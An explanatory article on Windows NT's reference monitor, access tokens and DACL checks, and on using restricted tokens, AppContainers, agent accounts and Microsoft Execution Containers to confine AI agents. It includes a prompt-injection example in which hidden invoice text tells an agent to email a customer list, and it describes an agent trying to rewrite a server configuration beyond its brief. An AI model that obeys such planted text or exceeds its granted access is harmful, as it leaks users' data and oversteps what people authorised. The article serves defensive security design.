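# Windows NT's Security Reference Monitor and Local Security Authority as a model for authorising AI agent actions

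## What are the Security Reference Monitor and the Local Security Authority?

The Security Reference Monitor (SRM) and the Local Security Authority (LSA) are the two central security components of Windows NT, which Microsoft first released in 1993 and from which all current versions of Windows descend. The SRM is part of the kernel, the innermost layer of the operating system, which ordinary programs cannot alter. The LSA establishes who a user is and records that identity, along with the user's groups and privileges, in a kernel object called an access token. Windows attaches a copy of the token to the programs the user runs. When a program asks to open a file or another protected resource, the SRM compares the program's token with the permissions on that resource and grants or refuses the request.

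Microsoft designed this arrangement for programs that people had written in advance. Many people now also run programs in which a language model chooses the next action while running. These programs also act on somebody's authority, and something has to limit what they can access. How far the NT design can limit them depends on the ideas behind it, which are older than Windows.

### The reference monitor

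In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but no system on the market could keep them safely apart. It commissioned a panel of specialists to plan the necessary research, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's conclusions. The panel worried most about a legitimate user with hostile intentions, who could log in normally and then write a program to reach data above his clearance. Locked doors and protected telephone lines do not stop such a user. Whatever controls the running of programs has to stop him, by limiting each program to the references that an outside authority has approved for its user.

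In Anderson's model, a subject is anything that can act, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can act on, such as a file, a device, a stretch of memory or another program. A right is one kind of access, such as reading, writing or executing. The whole policy is written in a table called the access matrix, which has a row for each subject and a column for each object. If the cell for a payroll program and the salary file contains only "read", the program may read salaries but not change them.

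A reference monitor enforces the table by checking every attempt by any program to use another program, a piece of data or a device before allowing it. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that carry out the check. They must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can grant itself any access. They must check every reference; if some programs are exempt, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other requirements themselves. And they must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that the checks always happen or that they give the right answer. Experts hired to attack the system, known as "tiger teams", could find holes but were no substitute for this analysis. Every team up to then had found some, but if one ever found none, the security of the system would still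 be unknown.

Anderson applied these requirements to a machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, which did not meet them. The hardware resembled a reference monitor in that a bounds register confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But the register did not check every reference, because a program that needed input or output had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the bounds check suspended. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor either. With its supporting software, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it more than once.

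Anderson's concept also assumes that the system has positively identified every user, that the hardware works, and that someone has secured the building and the communication lines. If the system misidentifies a user, the monitor will enforce the wrong permissions.

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience with systems of this kind. One of them, complete mediation, restates Anderson's requirement that no reference escape the check: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since.

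Least privilege, another of the eight principles, holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to honest programs as much as to hostile ones. It also leaves fewer programs and users to investigate when a privilege is misused. The principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse access unless there is a reason to permit it. A mistake in such a system tends to refuse access wrongly, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that may go unnoticed for a long time.

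Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) found that least privilege had become a standard part of security work, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

### One logon, from password to desktop

Suppose Maria, a bookkeeper, logs on to a computer running Windows NT 4.0. *How Windows NT Creates an Access Token*, a page from Microsoft's documentation for that version, gives the order of events. She first presses Ctrl+Alt+Del. Ordinary programs cannot intercept that combination, so the logon screen that appears is the real one and not an imitation designed to collect passwords. She types her name and password, and the logon process calls the LSA.

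The LSA passes the password check to an authentication package, a replaceable module that lets other companies add their own methods. The package looks for Maria in the accounts database, which belongs to the Security Account Manager (SAM). If her account is not local, the request goes to another package. If it is local and the password matches, the SAM returns her security identifier (SID), the unique value Windows uses to identify a user or group, and the SIDs of the global groups she belongs to. A local account's SID consists of a long number for the machine followed by a short one for the account, so accounts named Maria on two computers have different SIDs.

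The package then opens a logon session and passes the SIDs to the LSA. If the logon has failed, Windows deletes the session and Maria sees an error. Otherwise, the LSA builds the access token. Microsoft's *What Are Access Tokens?* explains that the LSA includes the SIDs of the user and her groups, and the privileges that local policy assigns to any of them. A Windows privilege is permission to perform a system task, such as making backups, rather than to open a particular file. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, the token in current versions also holds a SID for the logon session and the default permissions for anything the user creates.

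Windows now creates Maria's first process, which runs her desktop, and attaches the token to it. A process is a running program with its own memory. Microsoft's security guide to NT 4.0 (1998) defines a subject as the access token plus the program acting for the user, so Maria's process and its token now form a subject. When she opens a spreadsheet, the desktop's process starts a new process, which inherits a copy of the token. A thread, which is one strand of execution inside a process, can temporarily take on another user's identity, but O'Reilly's *What Is a Token?* explains that any process it starts in the ordinary way still gets the parent process's token. Everything Maria launches, and everything those programs launch, therefore carries her identity unless somebody arranges otherwise.

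Microsoft's stated aim was that the programs a user runs should have no greater access than the user has. This limit is fairly high. Maria's spreadsheet program can open every file that Maria can, including the many that have nothing to do with spreadsheets, which is much more access than the principle of least privilege would allow.

The token is also the kind of remembered result that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. If an administrator takes a privilege away from Maria at noon, Windows updates its stored policy at once, but her token keeps the privilege until she next logs on. For the change to take effect immediately, the administrator has to forcibly log her off.

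### Who does what, and why

According to *The Security Model*, another page of Microsoft's NT documentation, the SRM enforces the access and audit policy that the LSA defines. The LSA authenticates users, builds their tokens and keeps the local rules, such as who holds which privileges and which kinds of event to audit. When a program requests access to a resource, the SRM decides whether to allow it. Microsoft describes the SRM as comparing the group memberships in the token with the entries in the resource's security descriptor, a record of the resource's owner, permissions and audit settings. The exact order of that comparison matters a lot, but the principle is a lookup in Anderson's table. NT stores the table by columns, so each resource carries its own list of who may do what, and the resource's owner can change that list. When the audit rules require it, the SRM generates an audit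 record and sends it to the LSA, which passes it to the security log.

The SRM runs in kernel mode, where a faulty or hostile application cannot reach it. The LSA runs in user mode, the restricted mode in which applications run, but as a separate process with its own protected memory. This separation is a clear advantage on Anderson's criteria because the large amount of frequently changing code for password checking, account databases and replaceable authentication modules does not have to be in the kernel with the access check.

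Microsoft designed NT's security with the US government in mind. In *NT OS/2 Design Workbook Introduction*, Perazzoli (1989) listed security "at the C2 level" among the goals of the project, then called NT OS/2, and expected later versions to reach higher levels. C2 was a rating in the Department of Defense (1985) criteria, known as the Orange Book, and many US government installations required it. To earn it, a system had to identify and authenticate every user, let owners control access to their resources, give administrators a record of security events, and clear memory and disk space before another user received it. NT's logon sequence, permission lists and audit record path each meet one of these requirements.

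NT 3.5 obtained the C2 rating in 1995, and Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) records that NT 4.0 followed in December 1999. The government's evaluators most praised NT's use of the same checking routines for every type of protected object, whether a file on disk or a process in memory. In a passage that Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* quotes, they wrote that when security is not a requirement of the initial design, such uniform treatment is "virtually impossible through later add-ons". Anderson had said much the same about retrofits in 1972. This is a concern for anyone who wants to add an access check to an existing agent.

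C2 was a modest grade, however. The Orange Book had stricter levels above it, and the C2 evaluation involved reading source code and design documents and retesting after corrections, which is well short of the complete analysis that Anderson wanted. *Security*, a chapter of the handbook *Windows Internals*, explains that Windows trusts code running in the kernel, and that such code usually reaches objects through interfaces without an access check. Microsoft therefore overstates the SRM's reach when it tells driver developers that every access attempt must go through it and that "No exceptions or bypass mechanisms exist." By Anderson's rule, all the code in the kernel then belongs to the security mechanism. That is a great deal of code, because it includes device drivers from outside companies, and Microsoft has reported seeing a million distinct drivers in a month. The chapter describes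 the small, protected kernel as "an unrealized ideal". Microsoft's statement is much closer to the truth for ordinary programs in user mode, where AI agents normally run, apart from the rights that a program keeps once it has opened a resource.

### From programs to agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Maria might ask one to pay the invoices that arrived this week. The program sends her request to the model with a description of the available tools. The model proposes a step, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the work is finished. Nobody writes the sequence of steps beforehand. Windows treats an agent that Maria starts in the usual way as one more process with a copy of her token.

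A tool call is one action that the model proposes. It consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient and a message. The model produces only the text of the call. Software outside the model reads that text and executes it, so the call can be checked before it is executed.

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, one of Maria's invoices might contain a line of white text on a white background with an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. The model receives Maria's request and the invoice in the same stream of text, and it may act on both. If it does, a program that is authorised to read the customer list and send mail will make a tool call that Maria never wanted.

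NT's division of labour suits AI agents in one respect, even though a model selects their next action. Anderson's panel assumed that a program might attempt anything, so a reference monitor does not depend on predicting what programs will do. An agent running under Maria's token cannot open a file that Maria is not allowed to open, whatever the model outputs.

In 1972 the access matrix was meant to limit what a hostile user could do. In the invoice example, the user is honest and the hostile party is whoever wrote a document. The harmful act stays within that limit because it consists entirely of things the user may do. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "confinement" for the related problem of letting a borrowed program use data while making sure it cannot release them. They also observed that few systems kept any control over information after handing it out, and that those that did were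 incomplete.

The simplest correspondence between the two settings looks like this, and later sections test each row.

| Windows NT | AI agent | Function in both |
|---|---|---|
| Process with its access token | Agent run: one task, with the identity and rights it works under | Acts on someone's authority |
| Resource with its permissions | Tool, or the data behind it | Is the target of the action |
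| LSA | Identity and policy service | Establishes who is acting and holds the rules |
| SRM | Check before a tool call | Allows or refuses the action |

Services of the kind in the third row already exist. Microsoft's *Agent tokens* describes OAuth tokens for agents that work on a user's behalf. A program presents an OAuth token to a web service to show what it may do. These agent tokens preserve the user's identity and also identify the agent's side as the acting party, whereas a plain copy of Maria's access token does not identify a separate acting party.

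The last row is easy to get wrong, although it looks the most straightforward. Suppose a developer puts a careful check on an agent's "read file" tool but also gives the agent a tool that runs arbitrary commands. The agent can now read files without calling "read file", so the check has the same defect as the bounds register on the HIS 635. Anderson concluded in 1972 that it was feasible to secure a system on the machines of the day if it offered users only a fixed set of queries and trustworthy people built it, but not if users could write and run their own programs.

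## How does Windows decide whether to grant access?

A coding agent writes and runs its own programs. Such a program can request access to any protected resource, but Windows checks each request to open one before deciding whether to grant access.

Suppose Tom, a web developer, runs a coding agent on his PC to read and change the pages in his website folder. The agent also needs to read the web server's configuration file, which lists the folders the server publishes. Tom may edit this file, but the agent should not, because one wrong line could take the site down or publish private documents. While the agent is fixing a broken page, its model attributes the problem to the configuration, and the agent requests write access to the file from Windows.

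The SRM bases its decision on the token of the agent's process, the security descriptor of the file, and the rights that the process requests. *Windows Security Internals* (Forshaw, 2024) describes the check as a fixed set of rules that Windows applies to the token and the descriptor. The agent's reason for asking and the text it is about to write do not affect the decision.

### What the token holds

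Tom does not start the agent with a plain copy of his own token. He uses a launcher that first makes a restricted version, with these contents:

| Part of the token | Value for Tom's agent | Role in the check |
|---|---|---|
| User SID | S-1-5-21-2318445812-3516008893-216915059-1002 (Tom) | Matches permissions that name Tom |
| Group SIDs | S-1-1-0 (Everyone), S-1-5-32-545 (Users) | Match permissions that name a group |
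| Privileges | None that affect files | Can supply a few rights that the permissions do not |
| Integrity level | S-1-16-8192 (medium) | Can rule out a request before Windows reads the permissions |
| Restricting SIDs | S-1-5-21-1000-2000-3000-5001 (the agent) | Must pass a separate check of their own |
| Package and capability SIDs | None | Exist only in AppContainer tokens |

The number after "S-1-" identifies the authority that issued a SID. Forshaw lists 5 for Windows accounts and groups, 15 for application packages and 16 for integrity levels. Tom's SID comes from the examples in Forshaw's book. The agent's SID is made up and belongs to no account on the machine. Windows permits such synthetic SIDs, and OpenAI uses them to confine its coding agent, Codex, because they can appear in permission lists without belonging to a real user.

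A group SID in a token can be enabled or deny-only. An enabled SID can cause Windows to grant or refuse a request, but according to Microsoft's *Access Checks, part 2*, a deny-only SID can only cause it to refuse one. This lets a launcher weaken a token safely before giving it to an agent. Suppose a file's permissions deny access to the group Contractors and allow it to Users, and Tom belongs to both groups. If the launcher deleted the Contractors SID from Tom's token, the agent could open a file that Tom cannot. If the launcher marks the SID deny-only instead, the agent loses any access that came from the group, and Windows still refuses to open the file.

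A program can enable or disable the privileges in its token, but Microsoft notes that the function it uses to do this cannot add privileges the token lacks.

### What the security descriptor holds

A security descriptor holds permissions in its discretionary access control list (DACL). Its system access control list (SACL) mainly holds audit settings, but since Windows Vista it has also held the resource's integrity label. The descriptor also has fields for an owner and a group. Forshaw says the group field exists for compatibility with an old Unix-like subsystem and has no effect on access by Windows applications.

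Each entry in the DACL has a type (usually allow or deny), a SID, and an access mask. The mask is a 32-bit number in which each bit stands for one right. For a file, the lowest bit (0x1 in hexadecimal) is the right to read data, the next bit (0x2) is the right to write data, and 0x10000 is the right to delete the file. A mask of 0x3 therefore covers reading and writing.

The same bits mean different things on a folder, where 0x1 is the right to list the contents and 0x2 is the right to add a file. Forshaw warns that this makes it easy to misread a folder's permissions. To let the agent edit existing pages, Tom needs entries on the files themselves. He can set an entry once on the folder and mark it as inheritable, so that Windows copies it to the files inside.

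The configuration file in the example has this descriptor:

```
server.conf
  Owner: S-1-5-32-544 (Administrators)
  DACL:
    1. Allow  S-1-5-21-2318445812-3516008893-216915059-1002 (Tom)   0x3
    2. Allow  S-1-5-21-1000-2000-3000-5001 (agent)                  0x1
  Integrity label: none
```

The pages in the website folder have the same descriptor, except that the agent's mask is 0x3.

### The check, step by step

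A process has to state at the outset every right it wants, as a mask. It can also ask for a generic right such as "generic read", which Windows translates into the specific bits for that type of resource. The SRM then works through the request, and in outline the procedure looks like this:

```
check(token, descriptor, requested):
    remaining = requested

    # Integrity level
    if token.level is lower than descriptor.level
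       and descriptor.label bars any right in remaining:
        return DENY

    # Privileges
    if remaining includes ACCESS_SYSTEM_SECURITY:
        if token has SeSecurityPrivilege:
            remove ACCESS_SYSTEM_SECURITY from remaining
        else:
            return DENY
    if remaining includes WRITE_OWNER
       and token has SeTakeOwnershipPrivilege:
        remove WRITE_OWNER from remaining

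    # Owner
    if token contains descriptor.owner
       and the DACL has no OWNER RIGHTS entry:
        remove READ_CONTROL and WRITE_DAC from remaining

    # Permissions
    if descriptor has no DACL:
        return GRANT
    for each entry in the DACL, in order:
        if remaining is 0:
            stop reading
        if entry is inherit-only or token lacks entry.sid:
            go to the next entry
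        if entry is DENY and (entry.mask AND remaining) is not 0:
            return DENY
        if entry is ALLOW:
            remaining = remaining AND NOT entry.mask

    if remaining is 0: return GRANT
    otherwise: return DENY
```

The integrity step condenses *2.5.3.3 MandatoryIntegrityCheck Algorithm Pseudocode*, and most of the rest condenses *2.5.3.2 Access Check Algorithm Pseudocode*, both from Microsoft's protocol specifications. Microsoft's version reads the DACL to the end even after every requested right has been granted, but the result is the same because a deny entry doesn't affect a right that an earlier entry granted.

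Integrity levels are a later addition to the NT design. There are four (low, medium, high and system), and standard users receive medium and elevated users high, according to Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control*. A low-integrity process cannot write to a medium-integrity file even if the file's DACL allows it. Windows treats an unlabelled resource as medium and bars lower-integrity processes only from writing to it. A label can also bar them from reading or executing the resource, but someone has to set that label.

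This step changes nothing for Tom's agent, because the agent and the files all have medium integrity. If Tom ran the agent at low integrity, it could not alter any ordinary file, including his web pages, until he gave that file a low label. It could still read most of his files, because by default integrity levels protect data from alteration much better than from disclosure.

Windows considers privileges next. SeSecurityPrivilege lets its holder read and change a resource's SACL, which ordinary permissions do not allow. SeTakeOwnershipPrivilege lets its holder become the owner of a resource without any permission on it. Windows then automatically gives the owner of a resource two rights: READ_CONTROL, to read the security descriptor, and WRITE_DAC, to change the DACL. An agent whose token carries SeTakeOwnershipPrivilege can therefore take ownership of a forbidden file, add a DACL entry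 that allows it to write, and then open the file for writing. Each request would pass the check, as long as the integrity levels permitted it.

Owners get automatic rights so that they can't lock themselves out of their own files. These rights are also why Administrators, not Tom, own the configuration file in the example. If Tom owned it, a program running with a plain copy of his token could rewrite the permissions even if the DACL gave Tom only read access. An entry for a special SID called OWNER RIGHTS replaces the automatic rights with whatever the entry allows. Microsoft's pseudocode describes this exception loosely, as entries "from object owner", but the version of the check that Forshaw gives looks specifically for the OWNER RIGHTS SID.

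The SRM now reads the DACL, subtracts each permission it finds from the rights still outstanding, and grants the request only if none remain. It denies any right that the list does not include, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires. A request succeeds or fails as a whole, so a process that asks to read and write but is only entitled to read is denied both.

Since Windows 8, the kernel has also been able to evaluate allow entries with conditions, such as the token having a certain attribute. Forshaw points out that the kernel does not support conditional deny entries, so an administrator cannot rely on one to keep an agent away from a file. Organisations can also keep a central access policy separate from individual files. After a file's own DACL grants a request, Windows checks the request against the DACL of each central rule that applies, and refuses it unless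 every rule grants all of it. Central rules can therefore only restrict the access that a file's owner has given.

### The order of entries

Many people assume that a prohibition always overrides a permission. In Windows that depends on which comes first, and Microsoft's *Why does canonical order for ACEs put deny ACEs ahead of allow* has an example. A DACL has three entries:

1. Allow Alice to write.
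2. Deny Users reading and writing.
3. Allow Users to read.

Alice belongs to Users, and she can write to the file but not read it. If she asks to write, the first entry grants the right, so the second has no effect. If she asks to read, the first entry has no effect, and the second denies the request before Windows reaches the third.

Windows has a standard order, called canonical order, that prevents results like this by putting deny entries before allow entries. The reverse order would also be consistent, but it would make deny entries pointless, because any right not already granted by an allow entry would be refused anyway. Putting deny entries first lets an administrator allow a large group and still exclude some of its members.

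The SRM does not enforce this order. Forshaw explains that it relies on the program that wrote the list to sort the entries. Even in canonical order, an allow entry set directly on a file takes effect before a deny entry inherited from its folder, because direct entries come first. If Tom sets an inheritable deny entry against his agent on a folder of client records, and an installer has given the agent's SID direct access to one file inside, the agent can open that file.

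### A missing list and an empty one

A missing DACL and an empty DACL have opposite effects. If the descriptor has no DACL (a null DACL), Windows treats the resource as having no access policy, and Microsoft's *Null DACLs and Empty DACLs (Authorization)* states that any user who asks gets full access. If the DACL is empty, the SRM reaches the end of the list without finding a permission and refuses everybody. The owner can still use the automatic rights to read and correct the DACL.

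Null DACLs are the one case where this design does not refuse access by default, and they can arise without a programmer's error. *Sandbox*, the sandbox design document for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, warns that disks in the old FAT and FAT32 formats effectively have a null descriptor because those formats do not store permissions. Malicious code inside the sandbox can read and write files on such a disk if it can guess their paths. Many USB sticks use FAT32, so if Tom backs up the configuration file to one, the copy will not keep the original's permissions.

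### How a program can have less access than its user

Under the rules described so far, Tom's agent would have the same access as Tom, since his SID is in its token and the DACL allows him to write. In NT 4.0, programs mostly had the same access as their users. Later versions of Windows can restrict a program more than its user, and Microsoft's *Restricted Tokens* describes three ways for a launcher to do this. The launcher can remove privileges, mark SIDs as deny-only, or add a list of restricting SIDs.

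When a token has restricting SIDs, the SRM reads the DACL twice. It first looks for entries that match the user and group SIDs, then starts again with the full request and looks only for entries that match the restricting SIDs. It grants the request only if both passes allow it. Microsoft's protocol pseudocode covers only the first pass, so this account of restricting SIDs comes from Microsoft's documentation for programmers.

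Suppose a DACL contains only allow entries. Let *U* be all the bits that the entries for the user and groups allow, and *R* all the bits that the entries for the restricting SIDs allow. The process can obtain *U* AND *R*, the bits that appear in both. For the configuration file, *U* is 0x3 and *R* is 0x1, so the agent can obtain 0x1, the right to read. Adding a restricting SID to a token that had none can never increase the process's access, because the result always lies within *U*. Tom can therefore give the agent's SID any permissions without the agent gaining more access than he has.

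A fully restricted token is awkward to use because the agent's process must read Windows's own program libraries before it can do any work, and the permissions on those libraries do not mention the agent's SID. A working launcher would probably add a broad group such as Users to the restricting list, and each added group weakens the restriction. OpenAI documented this kind of gap in an experimental Windows sandbox for Codex. The sandbox used a restricted token but could not prevent Codex from creating, changing or deleting files in any folder where Everyone already had permission to write.

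OpenAI avoided part of the difficulty by using a write-restricted token. Windows makes the restricting pass for this token only when a process asks to write, so Codex can read what its user can read, including the program libraries, without any change to existing permissions. According to InfoQ (2026), the synthetic SID, named sandbox-write, had write access only to the current workspace and to other folders that the configuration listed. Permissions still protected sensitive locations inside the workspace, such as the folders where the version-control program Git keeps its records. However, the write-restricted token does not stop the agent from reading private files. Tom's fully restricted token does, but he has to write more entries.

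Windows 8 introduced another form of double check, the AppContainer. An AppContainer token has a package SID, which begins S-1-15-2 and identifies one application. It may also have capability SIDs, which begin S-1-15-3 and stand for access to a group of resources. According to NtDoc, a reference for low-level Windows functions, the system makes an additional check against these SIDs and against one called ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES (S-1-15-2-1). As with restricting SIDs, the user's own permissions are necessary but not enough.

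The main practical difference is that permission lists written before AppContainers existed block AppContainer processes by default, because Microsoft changed the kernel's access check. An entry for Everyone does not give such a process access. The list needs an entry for the package, for one of its capabilities or for ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES. This closes the gap in the experimental Codex sandbox, at least for files whose permissions do not mention application packages. Entries for ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES do not grant access to a stricter variant, the Less Privileged AppContainer, which needs entries for a narrower SID.

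Capabilities also control access to more than files. Chromium's developers found that Windows blocks an AppContainer process from the network if its token lacks the internet capability, so they add an AppContainer with no capabilities to their existing restricted token. A coding agent that can read private files but has no network connection of its own has fewer ways to send them elsewhere.

AppContainers run at low integrity, which would normally prevent them from writing to ordinary files. However, Microsoft explains that an entry granting access to a capability SID also admits low-integrity applications that have that capability. The integrity step in the outline above is therefore incomplete for AppContainers.

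### The website folder and the configuration file

Tom's agent makes four requests. Its token has the same integrity level as the files and no relevant privileges, and neither Tom's SID nor the agent's matches the files' owner, so Windows decides each request solely by the two passes through the DACL.

| Request | Mask | Remaining after ordinary pass | Remaining after restricting pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
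| Read and write index.html | 0x3 | 0 | 0 | Granted |
| Read server.conf | 0x1 | 0 | 0 | Granted |
| Write server.conf | 0x2 | 0 | 0x2 | Refused |
| Read and write server.conf | 0x3 | 0 | 0x2 | Refused |

The request to write the configuration has the binary mask 10. During the ordinary pass, the SRM finds Tom's SID in the first entry, whose mask is 11, and computes 10 AND NOT 11, which is 00. Tom may write to the file, so this pass succeeds.

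The SRM then restores the request to 10 and begins the restricting pass. It skips the first entry because Tom's SID is not among the restricting SIDs. The second entry matches the agent, but its mask is 01, and 10 AND NOT 01 is still 10. The list ends before the right to write has been granted, so Windows refuses the request and returns an "access denied" error to the agent.

The case in the last row of the table causes trouble in practice. An agent that only needs to read the configuration but opens it for reading and writing gets the same error as one trying to change it, and has to ask again for 0x1 alone. A developer who sees the error may conclude that the permissions are too strict and widen them, when the agent should have requested less access.

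The agent could not get round the refusal by changing the permissions, because that requires WRITE_DAC, which no entry in the list allows and which Windows gives automatically only to the owner. Real requests to open a file usually include a few more bits than the ones shown here, such as the right to read the file's attributes, and Windows handles them in the same way. The file system also adds some rules of its own. For instance, under Microsoft's *2.1.5.1.2.1 Algorithm to Check Access to an Existing File*, a program that is allowed to list a folder can also read the attributes of the files in it, whatever the files' own permissions are.

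### What happens after a grant

When the SRM grants a request, the process receives a handle, which it uses to refer to the resource from then on. Windows stores the granted rights with the opened resource. Microsoft's *Access-Checking*, which describes Windows 2000, calls these rights the granted access mask, and in the file-system specification the field that holds them is named GrantedAccess. When the agent later writes to the page it has opened, Windows checks that the handle includes the right to write, without reading the DACL again.

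This saves a lot of work, since a program may read or write a file thousands of times after opening it once. But a handle, like a token, can go out of date. Suppose the agent opens index.html at 11:55 with a mask of 0x3. At noon Tom decides that the page is finished and reduces the agent's entry to 0x1. At 12:05 the agent can still write to the page, because its existing handle carries 0x3. Windows applies the new permissions only when the agent closes the file and asks to open it again with 0x3, and it then refuses the request.

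How soon a change in permissions affects an agent depends on how long the agent keeps its files open. Many coding tools open, save and close a file within a fraction of a second, so the change affects the next edit. The delay is longer for resources that a program keeps open for hours, such as a log or a database file. If Tom needs the change to take effect at once, he has to get the handle closed, and the surest way to do that is to end the agent's process.

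Even that is not enough if another process has a copy of the handle. Windows lets one process duplicate a handle into another, and the receiving process can then use a resource that its own token would not let it open. Chromium depends on this. Its renderer, which interprets web pages, runs with a token so restricted that it can open almost nothing. The token's only restricting SID is S-1-0-0, which stands for nobody. The main browser process opens nearly everything the renderer needs and passes it the handles.

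A launcher could treat Tom's agent in the same way, by opening the configuration file with mask 0x1 and giving the agent a handle that can only read. The file would then need no entry for the agent's SID. But the launcher would have to request only the rights it intended to pass on. Windows also accepts a MAXIMUM_ALLOWED request, which covers every right the token can obtain, though Microsoft recommends against using it. A handle opened that way under Tom's ordinary token could write to the configuration, and so could an agent given a copy of the handle with full rights.

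## How does Windows now apply these mechanisms to AI agents?

Few people write a launcher like Tom's. An agent usually runs with the same privileges as the user who launched it, according to Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026).

An agent that a user starts like any other program runs with the user's access token, and so do the programs that the agent starts, such as a command shell or Git. If Tom started his agent this way, nothing in its token would distinguish it from his text editor, so he could not write a DACL entry that blocked the agent without also blocking himself.

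Microsoft has been changing this default since October 2025. It has created separate accounts for some agents, released software that runs agents or their code inside restricted containers, and announced a way to mark an agent's processes and tokens so that administrators can tell its activity from the user's.

### Microsoft's principles for agents

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) set four conditions for agents that use the new features. An agent should have its own account. It should start with few permissions and get access only to what the user explicitly provides, and the user should be able to withdraw that access at any time. A trusted source must have signed the agent's software, so that Windows can block an agent that turns out to be malicious or badly made. The agent should collect and process data only for clearly defined purposes.

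Microsoft followed this with a longer list in *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page it last revised that December. Microsoft assumes that attackers can target agents just as they target users and other software, so Windows must be able to contain what agents do. Agents must log their activities, and Windows should be able to verify these with a tamper-evident audit log. Users should be able to review an agent's plan, approve it and watch it run. An agent must never have more access than the user who started it, and its privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". It should see sensitive information, such as card numbers, only in contexts that the user has authorised. Nobody on the machine except the agent's owner, not even an administrator, should have special access to it.

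NT's access check cannot provide all of this. An ordinary DACL entry has no expiry date, so another program must remove the entry when a time-bound permission ends. Administrators can normally take ownership of any file on the machine, including an agent's. The SRM also cannot determine whether an agent is reading a card number to buy what the user asked for. Microsoft began with separate accounts and limited permissions, which are much closer to what NT already does.

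### An account for the agent

The first agent to use the new accounts was Copilot Actions, which operates ordinary programs by clicking, typing and scrolling. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the machine.

Suppose Maria, the bookkeeper, asks Copilot to sort her invoices. Windows runs the agent under a separate standard account, which has no administrative rights. The agent works in an agent workspace, which in this first version is a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It can open programs there while Maria works on her own desktop, and it has only a limited view of hers. Microsoft considers the workspace more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own copy of Windows.

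The agent's token carries the SID of the agent's account instead of Maria's. Other standard users cannot normally open her personal folders, so the SRM refuses the agent's requests until Windows grants its account access. Maria can see that access in the folder's ordinary permission settings, as if she had shared the folder with a colleague.

The agent can request access to six of Maria's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the version that Microsoft began to distribute in November 2025, turning the feature on let the agent read and write in all six. To limit this, she had to turn the feature off again. The December preview added a settings page for each agent, where she can always allow access, have Windows ask her every time, or never allow it. Windows asks by default.

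These choices are still coarse because, as Microsoft describes them, each covers all six folders as a group. With these choices, Maria cannot share her invoices in Documents while keeping her Pictures private. She also consents to a request for files, not to a particular use of them. Copilot Actions may separately ask her to approve a sensitive step, but the SRM is not involved in that approval.

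Withdrawing access may not take full effect immediately either. If Maria changes her choice to "never" while the agent has a spreadsheet open, the agent may still be able to use that file through its existing handle.

Outside the six folders, the agent can open anything that all authenticated users can open, such as the public folders, and by default it can use every program installed for all users. With a separate account, unlike with Tom's restricted token, the agent can have access that its user lacks. For example, if a file's DACL denies access to Maria by name and then allows all authenticated users, the agent can open the file but Maria cannot. Whether an agent complies with Microsoft's principle that it must not exceed its user's permissions therefore depends on how people have set each file's permissions.

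Windows treats the agent as another user, which has some odd results. If Maria shuts down her PC during a Copilot conversation, Windows may warn her that someone else is still using it. On some company computers, profile folders for agent accounts remained after the agent had finished.

Separate accounts and sessions have the advantage of being old and well understood. Microsoft described the workspace as built on recognised security boundaries, which are barriers whose failure it is prepared to treat as a vulnerability and repair under its usual servicing criteria. In December 2025 the workspace was still a preview for Windows Insiders, who test unfinished versions of Windows.

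### A policy outside the agent's control

Setting up a new account and desktop is a lot of overhead for a coding agent that runs many short commands. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is a software layer that runs agents or their generated code inside boundaries set by a policy file. Microsoft published a preview and the source code in June 2026. *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (CodeReport Global, 2026) reports that MXC became generally available on 7 October, with development kits for the programming languages Rust and JavaScript and Microsoft's .NET platform.

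*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement that October, gave the reason for the design: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Its example is very close to Tom's. A coding agent decides that changing the server's configuration is the fastest way to update a website, which may be reasonable from the agent's point of view but go beyond what the developer meant to allow. MXC therefore keeps the policy where neither the agent nor the code it generates can change it.

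A policy for code that Tom's agent has just written might look like this in outline, using the field names of the June version:

```
filesystem:
    readwritePaths:  C:\site
    readonlyPaths:   C:\server\server.conf
network:
    allowOutbound:   false
timeoutMs:           30000
```

The real file is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and also contains the command to run. Tom would have to add the folders that hold his programming tools, because a contained program is useless if it cannot read them. The June development kit included functions that compile one list of folders for the tools on the machine and another for temporary files. These functions spare Tom much of the work that made a fully restricted token awkward.

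Tom could not use the same policy for the whole agent if its model runs on a remote server, because the policy would cut the agent off from the model. Microsoft lets developers put model-generated code, a plugin, a tool, the program that runs the agent's loop, or the entire agent inside the container. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, uses MXC for the code it generates and runs.

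The choice determines how much the policy covers. If the agent edits files through a tool that runs outside the container, the policy does not limit those edits. Tom would then need a second policy for the agent program itself that allows the network access it needs.

### From the policy file to a token

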